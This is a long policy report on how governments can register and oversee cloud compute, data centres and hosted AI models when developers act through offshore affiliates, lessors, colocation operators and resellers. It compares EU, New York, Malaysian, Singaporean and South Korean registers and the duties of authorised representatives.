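# Registration and oversight of cloud compute and hosted AI models when the responsible party acts through an offshore intermediary

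## Who stands between a registry and the user of compute

In AI policy, compute means the processing capacity of the specialised chips used to train and run AI models. Developers rent much of it. A company that designs a model may rent chips from one firm, in a building owned by a second, and have a third sell the finished model, and these firms are often in different countries. Governments want to know who controls large amounts of compute and who offers powerful models to their citizens, but the name they have is often that of an intermediary. An intermediary is a party that stands between the responsible company and the authority, or between a provider and its users. It is offshore if it is based outside the territory of the authority that needs the information, and the term does not imply wrongdoing.

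### What a register is for

The simplest example is the register of companies, which *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) uses to introduce its proposal for national registers of advanced AI models. A company that registers must name an agent who can accept service of process, the formal delivery of the papers that begin a lawsuit or a public enforcement action. The entry gives an authority a name, a means of contact, and somebody it can fine or order to stop. The registrant is the person or company that is registered and owes the resulting duties.

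The US Federal Select Agent Program, which covers hazardous pathogens and toxins, requires a laboratory to name a responsible contact, the agents it handles and the people who have access to them. Officials then confirm the answers by inspection and run background checks on key staff. This works partly because people have to be in the same room as a pathogen to handle it. Chips can be used from another continent, so an inspector can count them in a data hall without learning who is using them. A register that records only the hall may therefore hold an accurate name but be of little help in identifying the user.

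### The parties and what each can see

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the sales channels of Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips. Some customers buy from Nvidia directly, some from server builders such as Dell or Super Micro, and some through distributors and resellers. The few large distributors rarely sell to the final customer and instead supply a much larger and looser network of small resellers around the world. Each seller knows its own buyer and can refuse the sale, but it knows less about where the chips go after that. Under US export rules, Nvidia and the server builders are responsible for what happens after a resale only if they have "knowledge" that the reseller means to divert the chips, although they must inquire if they see warning signs and may not deliberately avoid information.

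Whoever buys the machines may use them, lease them out or sell time on them. Infrastructure as a service (IaaS) is the renting of processing, storage or networks on which the customer runs its own software, and the usual name for the seller is a cloud provider. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, worked out what such providers already record, from privacy policies and from conversations with large and small firms. They found these layers:

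- The customer's name, billing address, payment details and internet addresses. Customers can fake much of this.
- The hardware a customer has ordered and the hours of use. Providers need these figures for the bill, and customers can hardly alter them.
- Power consumption and traffic between machines, which providers collect for maintenance.
- The customer's code and data, which providers by design do not normally inspect.

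A provider can probably tell a large training run from a model that is answering users, and can estimate how much compute either used, but it cannot tell which model is running or what data went into it. The evidence on telling workloads apart is encouraging but a little limited. One group of researchers trained software that distinguished ten types of AI model with 95 per cent accuracy, but Heim and colleagues point out that researchers in this field mostly ran the test workloads themselves, and that even a 5 per cent error rate may be too high when a false alarm goes to a regulator. Providers routinely close customers' accounts, but in 2024 they could not block a particular model without looking at the customer's code or data.

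Colocation adds another party, the data centre operator, which rents space, power and cooling to a tenant that owns or leases the machines. The operator knows its tenant, the number of racks and the electricity they draw, and it controls the doors and the power supply, but it has no account on the machines. Some of the classifiers that Heim and colleagues discuss needed only power readings, so an operator might in principle recognise heavy AI training from a tenant's electricity use, though the doubts about test conditions are more serious here than for a cloud provider. Operators typically guarantee availability of 99.9 to 99.999 per cent, according to *A Multi-Head Attention Approach for SLA Compliance Monitoring in Data Centers* (2026), so one that switches off a tenant without a legal order is likely to be in breach of contract.

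The next parties in the chain deal in models. The model developer trains the model. The model host, which may also be the developer, runs the model on its servers and offers access to it, so the host can log and refuse users' requests. A reseller buys compute or model access from a provider and sells it under its own contracts. The end user is the party that uses the compute or the model, however many contracts separate it from the provider.

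One firm can fill several of these roles. The largest cloud companies own the chips and the buildings, and some also develop models. Heim and colleagues argue that such a firm should not escape oversight by calling its own use internal. This rule is sensible, since a short chain between registry and user can be as opaque as a long one.

### Ordinary reasons for a long chain

Most intermediaries exist for ordinary commercial reasons. Chips and data centres have high upfront costs, which Heim and colleagues cite, together with economies of scale, as the reason AI developers so often rent. A leasing firm spreads the cost over years and carries the debt. A company may choose which affiliate signs the lease for tax reasons. A local reseller invoices in the local currency, supports customers in their own language, and may already hold the approvals a foreign company needs to sell to a bank or a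 ministry.

Governments also lengthen the chain of intermediaries. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) cites India's data centre policy and the European Commission's plans for AI as cases where officials want data centres on their own soil. A foreign provider that complies will often need a local partner, a local building or both. An authority that treated every intermediary as a warning sign would therefore suspect much of the industry, including firms that set up locally because the authority's own government asked them to.

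### Finding out who the customer is

Know your customer (KYC) checks are how a seller establishes who its customer is, who owns it and what it will do with the service. They began in finance as a defence against money laundering and terrorist financing, according to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025). For compute, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists the customer's identity, beneficial ownership, key personnel and stated purpose as things for the provider to verify.

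A company's beneficial owner is the natural person who ultimately owns or controls it. Its ultimate parent is the company at the top of its chain of corporate ownership. The two can be in different countries, for example when a person living in one country owns a holding company in another. A listed company with scattered shareholders has an ultimate parent but may have no single person in control. A rule's reach therefore depends on which test it uses. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers American export controls, uses the headquarters of the company and of its ultimate parent. Under BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), an exporter needs a licence to supply advanced AI chips to a company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, even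 if the company itself is based elsewhere. Here, "covered company" means any company that has its own headquarters in one of those places or whose ultimate parent does.

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks work better for renting out large clusters than for selling access to models. A customer who trains a large model is usually big, identifiable and committed to a long job. *Beyond Training* (2026) observes that a model host handles a high volume of small requests, many of which other software generates automatically. The host can check the account holder, but the account holder may own a program that serves thousands of other customers.

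### Three kinds of delegation

People use "delegation" for at least three different arrangements, and an authority that confuses them may think it has someone to hold responsible when it has only an address.

A representative is a person whom a company established elsewhere appoints to receive orders and answer an authority. The company delegates this task but keeps its customers, machines and files. The authority gains a party it can reach, but not records or control, because a representative with neither access to the files nor the standing to get an order carried out can only forward it to the company. If the company ends the appointment, the authority loses the party it could reach.

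When a provider sells through a reseller, or leaves an operator to deal with users in its place, the intermediary takes over the customer relationship: the contract, the identity checks, the billing and the decision to close an account. An authority can then lose sight of who the user is, because the provider's files list the reseller instead, and the user's name is in the reseller's files, in whatever country the reseller keeps them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes a related limit, that one provider's usage data does not cover what the same customer does with another provider. The upstream provider can cut off the reseller, and all of the reseller's customers with it, but may be unable to cut off only the customer who broke the rules.

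A state can also let an outside body keep its register or carry out its inspections, as some countries have done with their ship registers. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS accredit private auditors to verify where exported chips are and whether sellers did their KYC properly. Their reason is that BIS has too little money and staff for the volume of goods. No such accreditation existed when they wrote, in September 2026. McKernon and colleagues advise governments to run a register of models directly, with minimal outsourcing. The two recommendations are compatible, since a government could keep the register itself and pay others to inspect the data centres.

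In this arrangement, the state risks losing control of the records, if they stay in the outside body's systems, and of the judgement of what counts as a satisfactory answer. If the body is foreign, the state may also be unable to compel it. A 2026 US indictment, which Avellar and Grunewald describe, suggests why that judgement matters. Prosecutors allege that men affiliated with Super Micro set out dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers in place of machines already shipped to China, and that one of the men posed at the inspection as an assistant from the facility's local law firm. An official who received only a certificate from that visit would have had no reason to be suspicious.

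Resellers and representatives are easy to confuse because one firm can be both. If a reseller agrees to act as the developer's representative in the reseller's own country, the authority there can reach a firm that also holds customer records. A law firm appointed to the same role holds no customer records, but its entry on the register could look identical to the reseller's.

### An invented chain

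The companies and countries in this example are invented. A developer headquartered in a covered country (Macau or a country under a US arms embargo) has an affiliate in country A. The affiliate rents 800 Nvidia H100 chips from a leasing firm in country B. The chips are in a colocation hall in country C. The affiliate trains a model on them and then runs it there, which makes the affiliate the model host. A reseller in country D sells access to the model. The example uses 800 chips because that is just above the threshold in the US remote access rule of November 2026. TechCrunch, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), equates that threshold with about 750 H100s.

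The rental part of the invented case follows a real pattern. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts that in the mid-2020s companies headquartered in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips, but it appeared that they could rent time on them in data centres elsewhere. In the invented case, the affiliate in country A would need a licence to buy the chips because of its ultimate parent. The leasing firm, which has no such parent, buys them instead.

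| Party | Where a register might show it | What it could tell an authority about use |
|---|---|---|
| Developer (covered country) | As ultimate parent, if the form asks for one | The model's purpose and how it was trained |
| Affiliate (country A) | Company register in A | What the chips are doing; the requests that reach the model |
| Leasing firm (country B) | As owner of the machines or as cloud provider | The affiliate's name, chips and hours rented, perhaps machine readings |
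| Colocation operator (country C) | As operator of the data centre | The tenant's name, racks, power drawn |
| Reseller (country D) | As supplier of the model in D | Who bought access and what they declared |
| End users of the model (anywhere) | Nowhere | Their own use |

In this chain, "the user" can mean either the affiliate, which uses the compute on behalf of its parent, or the reseller's customers, who use the model. A register of data centres helps trace the affiliate and a register of models helps trace the reseller, but either register alone may not help trace both.

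Several governments could claim authority over parts of the chain. Richardson and colleagues describe the two usual grounds, which are territory and nationality. Country C can regulate the hall because it stands there, and country B can regulate the leasing firm wherever its machines are. They add that turning a claim into control depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and agreements between states. Their survey of 775 data centre projects outside the United States suggests that an operator's nationality is often harder to establish than a project's location, since they could identify no operator for 53 per cent of the projects. They worked from public reports up to the third quarter of 2024, so the host governments may well have known more.

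Suppose an authority in country C asks whether the 800 chips trained a model last month, and for whom. The only party it can readily compel is the colocation operator, which can provide a power reading and the name of the leasing firm. The leasing firm could name the affiliate and the hours, but only the affiliate and its parent know which model it was. Or suppose an authority in country D wants to find the person who used the model to write malicious software. The reseller has the customers' names. The affiliate may have the text of the requests, each marked with the reseller's account number. To connect a request to a person, somebody has to compare the two sets of logs, which are in different countries.

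## Deciding what to register and in whose name

An authority setting up a register of compute or models has to choose a unit, the kind of thing that gets an entry, and a registrant, who files the entry and is responsible for it. The unit could be the chip, the cluster, the data centre, the customer account, the model or the company. An intermediary can hide something under any of these units, but what it can hide varies, so the choice depends on what the authority most needs to know.

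### The unit

A chip has a serial number and can be in only one place, so a register can record it from the factory through every sale. The register entry lists the chip's owner and location but not its user. In the hypothetical chain, the leasing firm in country B could register all 800 chips truthfully, and the register would still not show the affiliate that trains models on them. A dishonest owner can also separate the serial number from the chip, as prosecutors allege in the Super Micro case.

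A cluster is a group of chips connected closely enough to work on one job. This is closer to what worries governments, because training a large model takes many chips at once. But where a cluster ends depends on how it is defined. An owner can stay below a threshold by putting half the machines in a second company, or by renting 400 chips to each of two affiliates with the same parent. A cluster register therefore needs a rule for adding up related holdings.

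Data centres are the easiest unit to find because they do not move and need a large grid connection, and the state they stand in has clear authority over them. Registering by data centre fails for colocation, because one hall may contain the machines of dozens of tenants, and an entry listing the operator's name and the power supply omits them all.

The customer account is closest to actual use, since the provider already bills each account for hardware and hours. But a reseller may serve hundreds of customers through a single account, and one customer can open accounts with several providers in the names of different affiliates. Registering accounts would also give the government a record of the commercial relationships of thousands of ordinary companies. One way to meet this serious objection is to leave the records with the provider and give the authority a right to request them.

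A register of models stays useful when a host moves its servers to another country, but models are easy to copy and alter. A host can train a model a little further, rename it and present it as its own work, and a reseller can sell it under another brand. The register therefore needs a rule for when a changed copy counts as a new model. The party most likely to know about a change also has a reason not to report it.

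Registering companies is cheap and familiar, and an authority can fine a company. But a company is also the easiest unit to create. The developer in the covered country could set up a new affiliate in country A within days, and a register without a field for ownership would show a local company with a local address.

### The registrant

The legal owner of the machines may be a bank or financing company that holds title and has never seen the data hall, even though the owner seems the natural party to ask. The hall's operator is easy to reach, but it does not know its tenants' customers and so can leave them out of the entry. Requiring the tenant to register gets closer to the machines, although the tenant may itself be a reseller or someone else's affiliate.

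The developer of a hosted model knows the most about it but may be beyond the regulator's reach. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), it will not know who runs copies. The host is easier to identify because its servers answer the requests, but if it has renamed the model, that can hide who developed it.

Since no single party knows the whole chain, the best registrant is usually the nearest party that the authority can compel and that already has the next party's name on file. The entry should include that name. In the invented chain, the operator would name the leasing firm, the leasing firm would name the affiliate, and the affiliate would name its parent and its reseller. The registers now in force or about to start require very little of this information.

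### The EU register of cloud and data centre providers

Article 27 of NIS2, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022) on cybersecurity, requires the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to keep a register of companies that provide cloud computing, data centre services and several other digital services. Each company files with its national authority, which passes the entry on. The fields are:

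- the company's name, its sector and the type of service
- the address of its main establishment and its other legal establishments in the EU, or of its representative if it has none
- email addresses and telephone numbers, including the representative's
- the member states where it provides services
- its ranges of internet addresses

The form has no field for customers, owners or an ultimate parent. National authorities may see the register if they ask ENISA, and companies have up to three months to report a change. The register lists companies that provide a service, so a developer that runs a data hall purely for its own use would not normally appear.

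If the invented hall stood in the EU, the colocation operator would be in the register, provided it was at least medium-sized. The leasing firm might be too. However, the directive defines cloud computing as access to a "scalable and elastic pool of shareable computing resources", and a firm that leases 800 fixed machines to one customer could argue that its service doesn't meet that definition. The affiliate's name would not appear in either company's entry.

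Article 28 of the same directive treats internet domain names quite differently. Companies that register domain names, including resellers and firms that register on behalf of customers who want privacy, must keep a database of the people who hold the names, have procedures to verify the data, and answer justified requests from legitimate enquirers within 72 hours. So the European Union already has a working legal model for reaching a customer through a reseller without collecting every customer's name centrally, but it has not applied that model to compute.

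National authorities also withhold internet address ranges from ENISA for security reasons, to limit what an intruder could learn from a single break-in there. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) would remove this exception. It would also extend the register to all companies that NIS2 classes as essential or important, and shorten the time for reporting changes to two weeks. It would add no field for owners or customers, so the register would be larger and more current but would still identify only the provider.

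The register's completeness depends on the member states, which had until October 2024 to write NIS2 into national law. Some had still not done so in June 2026, according to *NIS 2 across the EU* (2026), a law firm's survey, and the Commission had opened infringement proceedings against several. A provider in a country that was late may have had no national procedure for registering.

### The EU energy database

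The second European register covers data centres with an installed computing load of at least 500 kilowatts. The European Commission set it up to help governments plan and to assess how efficiently the sites use energy and water, not to find AI developers. Operators report on the previous year by 15 May each year, either directly or through a national platform, as the industry association EUDCA explains on its page *energy efficiency directive*.

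That threshold is low enough to matter for AI. A server with eight H100 chips can draw about 10 kilowatts, so the 800 chips in the invented chain need roughly one megawatt, twice the threshold. The energy directive requires the names of the data centre's owner and operators, which is more than NIS2 requires, but "owner" here means the owner of the site. There is no field for the tenants who own the machines or for the tenants' customers.

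Operators do not always know enough about the machines even for energy reporting. DIGITALEUROPE (2024), which represents technology companies, asked the Commission to specify which data points colocation operators would be able to disclose. It also asked that data centres report one consistent set of information once, to avoid duplication. This second request is reasonable, and a government that wants an AI register could meet it by adding a few fields to a form operators already fill in.

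Data centre operators would first have to fill in the EU register. The International Institute of Refrigeration's *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres*, citing a Commission report of June 2025, says that about 770 data centres reported in the first round, some 36 per cent of those eligible. The number eligible is an estimate, a little over 2,000. A register with that response rate can support statistics, but an authority cannot infer anything from a site's absence.

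The public sees only totals because a rule accompanying the database obliges the Commission and the member states to keep the figures for individual data centres confidential. Schmidt and Joyner (2026), in *How Big Tech Lobbied the EU to Hide Data Centers' Environmental Toll*, traced this clause to nearly identical text that Microsoft and DIGITALEUROPE had each submitted in early 2024. Ten legal scholars told the investigators that the clause may breach the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on public access to environmental information. Lighthouse Reports' *Data Centre Silence* (2026) describes a legal challenge that seeks disclosure.

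Companies have a case for some secrecy. A list of who rents how many chips would give competitors information about a developer's plans and show thieves where to look. But this clause covers everything about a single site, however harmless, and it shuts out the journalists and researchers who might notice an error. A narrower rule could make the site's operator, location and size public and let only officials see who its tenants and customers are.

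### The AI Act database and New York's register

The EU's AI Act sets up a database of AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 49 requires the provider, or its authorised representative, to register before putting the system on the market, and Article 71 makes most entries public. The Omnibus, a July 2026 amendment to the Act, postponed the main duties for these systems to December 2027, so few entries are likely before then.

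The unit of registration is a finished system with a stated purpose, so the invented model would not get an entry simply for being powerful. If one of the reseller's customers builds a recruitment tool on the model and sells the tool in the EU under its own name, that customer becomes the provider and files the entry. The entry describes the tool's purpose and logic but has no separate field for the underlying model, so an official who found a fault in the model could not use the database to list the other products that rely on it.

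New York has chosen to register companies. Its RAISE Act applies to large frontier developers, which have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million. They must register from November 2026, before the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, by filing a statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The statement covers who owns the developer, which neither NIS2 nor the AI Act database includes as a field.

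The high threshold keeps costs down because only a handful of companies have to file, and they can easily afford it. It also excludes most arrangements that involve rented offshore compute. Running at a typical 40 per cent of their rated speed, 800 H100s perform about 10²⁵ operations in a year, so the hypothetical affiliate would need ten years to reach New York's threshold on those chips alone. A developer that rented from a dozen such halls could reach it within a year, but the office would have to learn about the other eleven from the developer itself.

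| Register | Who files | Owners or customers recorded | Who can read an entry | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENISA register (NIS2) | The provider; a representative can act for one outside the EU | Neither | National authorities, on request | Within three months of a change |
| EU energy database | The data centre's operator | The site's owner; no tenants or customers | The Commission and member states; the public sees totals | Yearly |
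| AI Act database | The provider or its authorised representative | No owners; public bodies register their own use | The public, apart from a restricted part for police and migration uses | The provider keeps it current |
| RAISE Act | The developer | Owners; no customers | The state's oversight office | At least every two years, and after a change of ownership |

None of the four has a field for a private customer. Where the law lets a representative file, the entry may show a law firm's address even though the company's staff and machines are all elsewhere. The next section covers the representative's duties.

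### Malaysia's disclosure plan

Malaysia is the first country in this comparison to plan a count of AI chips, and it started with almost no information. Its export controls of July 2025 apply when advanced American chips leave the country or pass through it. On 12 November 2026 Johari Abdul Ghani, the minister of investment, trade and industry, announced a law that would require data centres to disclose their operators, locations, electricity use and the number of graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips most AI work runs on) they import. Malaysiakini's *政府将立法监管数据中心，研究取缔管制晶片再出口* (2026) adds that he wants to know the background of the operators and of the large cloud companies behind each site. *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that the duty would fall on companies applying to build data centres, while other accounts apply it to data centres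 in general. The difference is large because 117 projects had already been approved, 55 of which were running.

Later that month Johari narrowed the plan. He told a Malaysian newspaper, in a written reply that The Jakarta Post republished, that operators will have to declare only GPUs under US export controls. This spares conventional data centres some paperwork, but it lets the US government decide which chips Malaysia registers. If the United States removes a chip from its list, Malaysia no longer registers it, even if Malaysia has its own reasons to track it.

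In the same reply Johari said that his ministry did not yet have details from operators about their customers based in China, but was collecting customer information and would continue to do so under the new requirements. The timing was awkward because the US remote access rule had taken effect on 19 November, giving data centres that supply large amounts of compute to companies headquartered in China 90 days to obtain a licence. The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs* reports that on 1 December he told Parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips," and said he had asked the United States for a list. A government that does not know who is importing the chips cannot check what operators declare.

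Royce Tan, an MBSB Research analyst quoted in The Jakarta Post, found the gap understandable because nobody had required operators to disclose their customers, and most had signed confidentiality agreements with them. He added that colocation operators may know little about who ultimately uses the computing capacity. A law can override the confidentiality agreements, but operators still can't disclose names they never had.

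The case that prompted much of the scrutiny shows how the planned fields could miss the user. YTL Power runs a colocation data centre in Johor. The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix, a subsidiary of the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, operated Nvidia chips there for the Chinese company Alibaba. YTL calls the reports linking it to the controversy "completely untrue" and says the US rule does not affect colocation, according to Malaysiakini's *YTL Power denies Johor data centre facilitated Nvidia chip transfers to China*. Megaspeed also denies wrongdoing.

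*US chip curbs tilt Malaysia's data centres towards American giants* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that the ministry describes Speedmatrix as a tenant that imported its own servers and chips. If the law requires each data centre to report the GPUs it imports, a colocation operator could truthfully report none. Even if the operator had to count its tenants' chips, the entry would list only YTL's name, an address, a power figure and the number of chips. That would not help settle the allegation, which is about who used the chips. The law should require the tenant to register too, and to state for whom it runs the machines.

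Johari's statements suggest that the government has little information about re-exports. On 12 November he said that some parties had rented space, imported GPUs and then re-exported them. Six days later he said that Malaysia had not received evidence of illegal re-exports by tenants and would want to see the shipping manifests, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*. Comparing the number of chips imported with a later count in the data hall would at least show whether any had gone missing.

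Electricity figures are a weaker check. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) cites an argument from Tom's Hardware that power use can reveal discrepancies but isn't enough to work out the number of chips. That seems right, because it would be obvious that something was wrong if a hall declared 8,000 H100s but drew only one megawatt, whereas a shortfall of 50 chips would be too small to distinguish from variation in cooling loads and idle machines. The minister had not said whether operators must give models and serial numbers or whether officials would inspect.

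It is also unresolved who may read the entries. Johari told Parliament that officials needed the American list to create records in a "public registry". Tan wants a secure, confidential channel so that the authorities can identify affected sites without exposing commercial information. A registry could serve both aims if it listed sites and operators in a public part and recorded chips and customers in a closed part.

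The disclosure law is separate from Malaysia's planned Digital Infrastructure (Data Centre) Bill, which covers the sector's governance more broadly and which the Digital Ministry expects to bring to Parliament in 2027. The digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, has said the government is considering requiring data centre operators to report incidents, because they currently don't have to tell anyone when a flood damages a data centre.

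Neighbouring Singapore passed a licensing law in October 2026. According to CNA's *MPs back tighter data centre regulations but raise questions on competitiveness, sustainability*, data centres need a licence if their computing load is at least 3 megawatts, and major cloud providers need one if they earn at least S$100 million a year from users in Singapore. The 800 chips in the invented example would draw too little power to bring a data centre under this law by themselves. The revenue test suits a law about disruption to local businesses, but a provider that rented machines in Singapore only to foreign affiliates would earn nothing that counts towards it.

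### Registers of models and of chips

Gillian Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed a different unit of registration, the large AI model, in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (2023). Developers would tell a government office how they built each model and what it can do. The office would keep the details confidential, which answers much of the objection about trade secrets. The law would forbid companies from offering or buying the services of an unregistered model.

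That ban makes the idea promising for offshore cases. Country D cannot easily fine a developer in a covered country, but it can fine the reseller on its own territory, which gives the reseller a reason to demand the particulars from its supplier. The supplier may still provide false or incomplete particulars. The reseller cannot check how the model was trained, and if the affiliate has renamed an existing model, the office in country D will register it as new. Country D should therefore require the entry to name the developer, the host and the reseller separately, and to state where the host's servers are. Country D could then use the model register to trace the affiliate, but not the 800 chips unless the entry also had to name whoever supplied the compute for training.

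Such a register also needs protection, because it would bring together descriptions of a country's most capable models, including dangerous abilities that their developers had found. The office does not need to hold the models' weights, which would be the most valuable thing to steal, so they can be left out.

Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes how an inspector could use chips to verify that nobody had broken a rule on large training runs. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was training. The company that trained the model would keep a record of the run, and an inspector would pick chips at random and check whether their snapshots matched the record. For the random choice to be meaningful, the inspector would need a register of chips and their owners.

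An inspector can probably detect a forbidden run by examining a small share of registered chips. Suppose a country has 80,000 registered chips and the run used 800 of them, or 1 per cent. If the inspector examines 300 chips at random, the chance that none took part is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, which leaves about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that did. If the owner never registered the 800, the chance is zero however many registered chips the inspector examines. This is why Shavit wants the register to begin at the factories, where there are few producers to watch. Beginning there also keeps the initial cost low. Most of the expense would come later, from recording resales and visiting halls to look at the machines.

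In the invented chain, the chip register leads an inspector to the leasing firm and the hall in country C. A snapshot could then show that the chips had trained a model. But the affiliate has the record of the training run and the leasing firm does not, so the lease has to require the affiliate to keep the record and produce it. Snapshots also need working software, and Shavit's was a design for future chips. A register of owners and serial numbers could start with the chips already in use.

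The two proposals cover opposite ends of the chain, and a government could connect them by adding one field to each. The model's entry would name the company that supplied the compute for training, and the chip's entry would name the current lessee. An official in country D could then trace the chain from the reseller to the affiliate, the leasing firm, and finally the hall. Three of those four parties are outside country D, so the official would still depend on other governments to keep similar registers and share the entries.

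## Appointing a representative who can be held to account

A foreign provider appoints its representative through a mandate, a written document that sets out the representative's powers and tasks. The mandate's contents determine whether an authority gets documents and cooperation or only an address. Friedl (2025), writing for the law firm Taylor Wessing, finds that the EU's data protection, online platform, cybersecurity and medical device laws all require such an appointment, and the AI Act follows their pattern.

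### The mandate under the AI Act

Article 54 of the AI Act has applied since August 2025 to general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies build into their own products. A provider established outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative inside it before placing such a model on the market. Under the text at artificialintelligenceact.eu, the mandate must empower the representative to:

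- verify that the provider has written the technical documentation and met its other duties for the model
- keep a copy of that documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market, with the provider's contact details
- give the AI Office, the European Commission department that supervises these models, whatever it needs to check compliance, on a reasoned request
- cooperate when the AI Office or a national authority takes action over the model, even if another company has built it into a product

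The provider must enable the representative to perform these tasks. Authorities may write to the representative in addition to the provider or instead of it, so they need not serve papers abroad. But the article sets no fixed deadline for a reply and does not require staff, expertise or funds, so a one-person company with a rented desk would qualify.

The duty to verify is hard for such a company to meet. For the most powerful models, the provider's duties include testing for dangerous abilities and protecting the model from theft. A law firm can confirm that a test report exists, but it would need engineers to judge whether the tests were any good. A representative that charges little will probably just collect a signed declaration from the provider and file it.

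The documentation must include the amount of compute used for training. If country D in the invented chain were an EU member, the AI Office would learn from the representative's file how much compute the affiliate had used, but the file would not have to name the leasing firm that supplied it.

Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence need no representative, as long as they publish the weights, architecture and usage information. The exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The affiliate's 800 chips would take about a year to reach that threshold, so the affiliate could train a model for six months, publish it and appoint nobody. One reason for the exemption is that anyone can examine a published model without the provider's help. But an authority that wants to know who paid for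 the training, or whose machines it ran on, still has nobody in the EU to ask.

For high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, the equivalent provision is Article 22. According to the European Commission's *Article 22*, the representative must keep the provider's declaration that the system meets the rules, the technical documentation and any certificate, again for ten years. It must also register the system or check the provider's entry, and give the authorities access to the system's automatic logs, but only "to the extent such logs are under the control of the provider". If a separate host keeps the logs, the representative does not have to produce them. Authorities have little experience with Article 22 so far because the Omnibus postponed its application, until 2028 for some systems, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports.

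### Resignation and replacement

Under both articles, a representative that has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act must end the mandate and immediately tell the authority why. That authority is the AI Office for a general-purpose model and the national market surveillance authority for a high-risk system, along with the body that certified the system, if there is one.

Requiring a representative to resign and report a client it believes is breaking the law gives the authority an early warning from somebody who has seen the file, but it also removes the authority's local contact just as an investigation is likely to begin. The representative also has a financial reason to stay quiet, because reporting the client means losing the fee. A representative required to stay on, however, would be lending its name to conduct it believed was illegal. A better rule might require the representative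 to report at once, then keep the documents and accept orders until a successor takes over or a fixed period ends.

Neither article describes a handover or requires the representative to notify the authority when the mandate ends for some other reason, such as the provider stopping payment or finding somebody cheaper. An official might first learn of the change when a letter is returned undelivered.

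The EU's Medical Device Regulation handles a change of representative better. Article 12 requires an agreement between the manufacturer, the new representative and, where practicable, the old one. The agreement sets the date of the change, covers the transfer of documents and obliges the outgoing representative to forward any complaints it still receives. A regulator could adopt most of this for AI models with few changes beyond the names of the documents.

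### Cloud and data centre providers under NIS2

NIS2 requires a much narrower mandate. Under Article 26, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, a cloud or data centre provider that offers services in the EU but is not established there must designate a representative in one of the member states it serves. The mandate must cover the provider's duties under the directive, including incident reporting. Authorities can address the representative in place of the provider, according to the definition reproduced in *Representative*, from the EU's railway agency (ERA). Article 26 does not require the representative to hold any documents, check the provider's compliance or resign if the provider breaks the law.

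Providers have an incentive to appoint a representative. A provider with a representative falls under the jurisdiction of the member state where the representative is established. If it has none, any member state where it offers services may take legal action against it. However, the provider chooses its supervisor by choosing where the representative is established, and it might pick a member state that was late in adopting the directive.

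The duty depends on where a provider's customers are rather than where its machines are. According to the recitals (the explanatory notes that precede the articles), having network and information systems in a country does not by itself make that country the provider's main establishment, and a provider offers services in the EU only if it plans to serve people there. If the hall in country C were in the EU, and the leasing firm in country B kept 800 chips in it but rented them all to an affiliate outside the EU, the firm would probably need no representative.

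The European Commission's proposal to enlarge the NIS2 register would also require newly registered companies based outside the EU to appoint a representative. It would not add to representatives' duties, and it would not help with the leasing firm, because companies would still need a representative only if they offer services in the EU.

### South Korea's domestic agent

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and calls the representative a domestic agent. Article 36 applies to AI companies that have no address or place of business in the country and are above a certain size. The lawyer 이수경 (2026), in *국내대리인 역할은 무엇?*, sets out the four triggers, any one of which is enough:

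- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won in the previous year, about $660 million
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won in the previous year, about $6.6 million
- an average of at least one million users a day in Korea over the last three months of the previous year
- an earlier fine for disobeying an order from the science ministry to stop or correct a breach

Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea becomes 1st nation to enact comprehensive law on safe AI usage* (2026) describes the 10 billion won as domestic sales, but *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government summary for exporters, describes it as revenue from AI services, as does 이수경. The newspaper reported that OpenAI and Google met the criteria.

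The size thresholds all use figures from the previous year, which leaves a gap for new companies. An affiliate that starts serving Korean users in January has no prior-year revenue or users, so it appears to need no agent until the following January. Its parent could then replace it with another new affiliate and avoid the requirement for another year, unless the ministry treated the two as one business. The EU's rule does not have this gap because it applies before the first sale.

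*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, objects to the revenue and user thresholds for a different reason. It argues that oversight should depend on whether a system is high-impact, Korea's term for AI used in areas such as medical care, hiring and lending, and should treat foreign and domestic companies alike. This is partly persuasive, since a small foreign company can sell a dangerous system. But a domestic company already has an address where officials can find it, so a duty that applies only to foreign companies makes up for a real difference.

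The agent's three tasks are to submit the results of safety measures for the most advanced models, to ask the ministry to confirm whether a system counts as high-impact, and to support the safety measures for high-impact systems, including checking that the documents are accurate and up to date. The company must report the agent's name and contact details to the ministry, publish them online, and update them without delay if they change.

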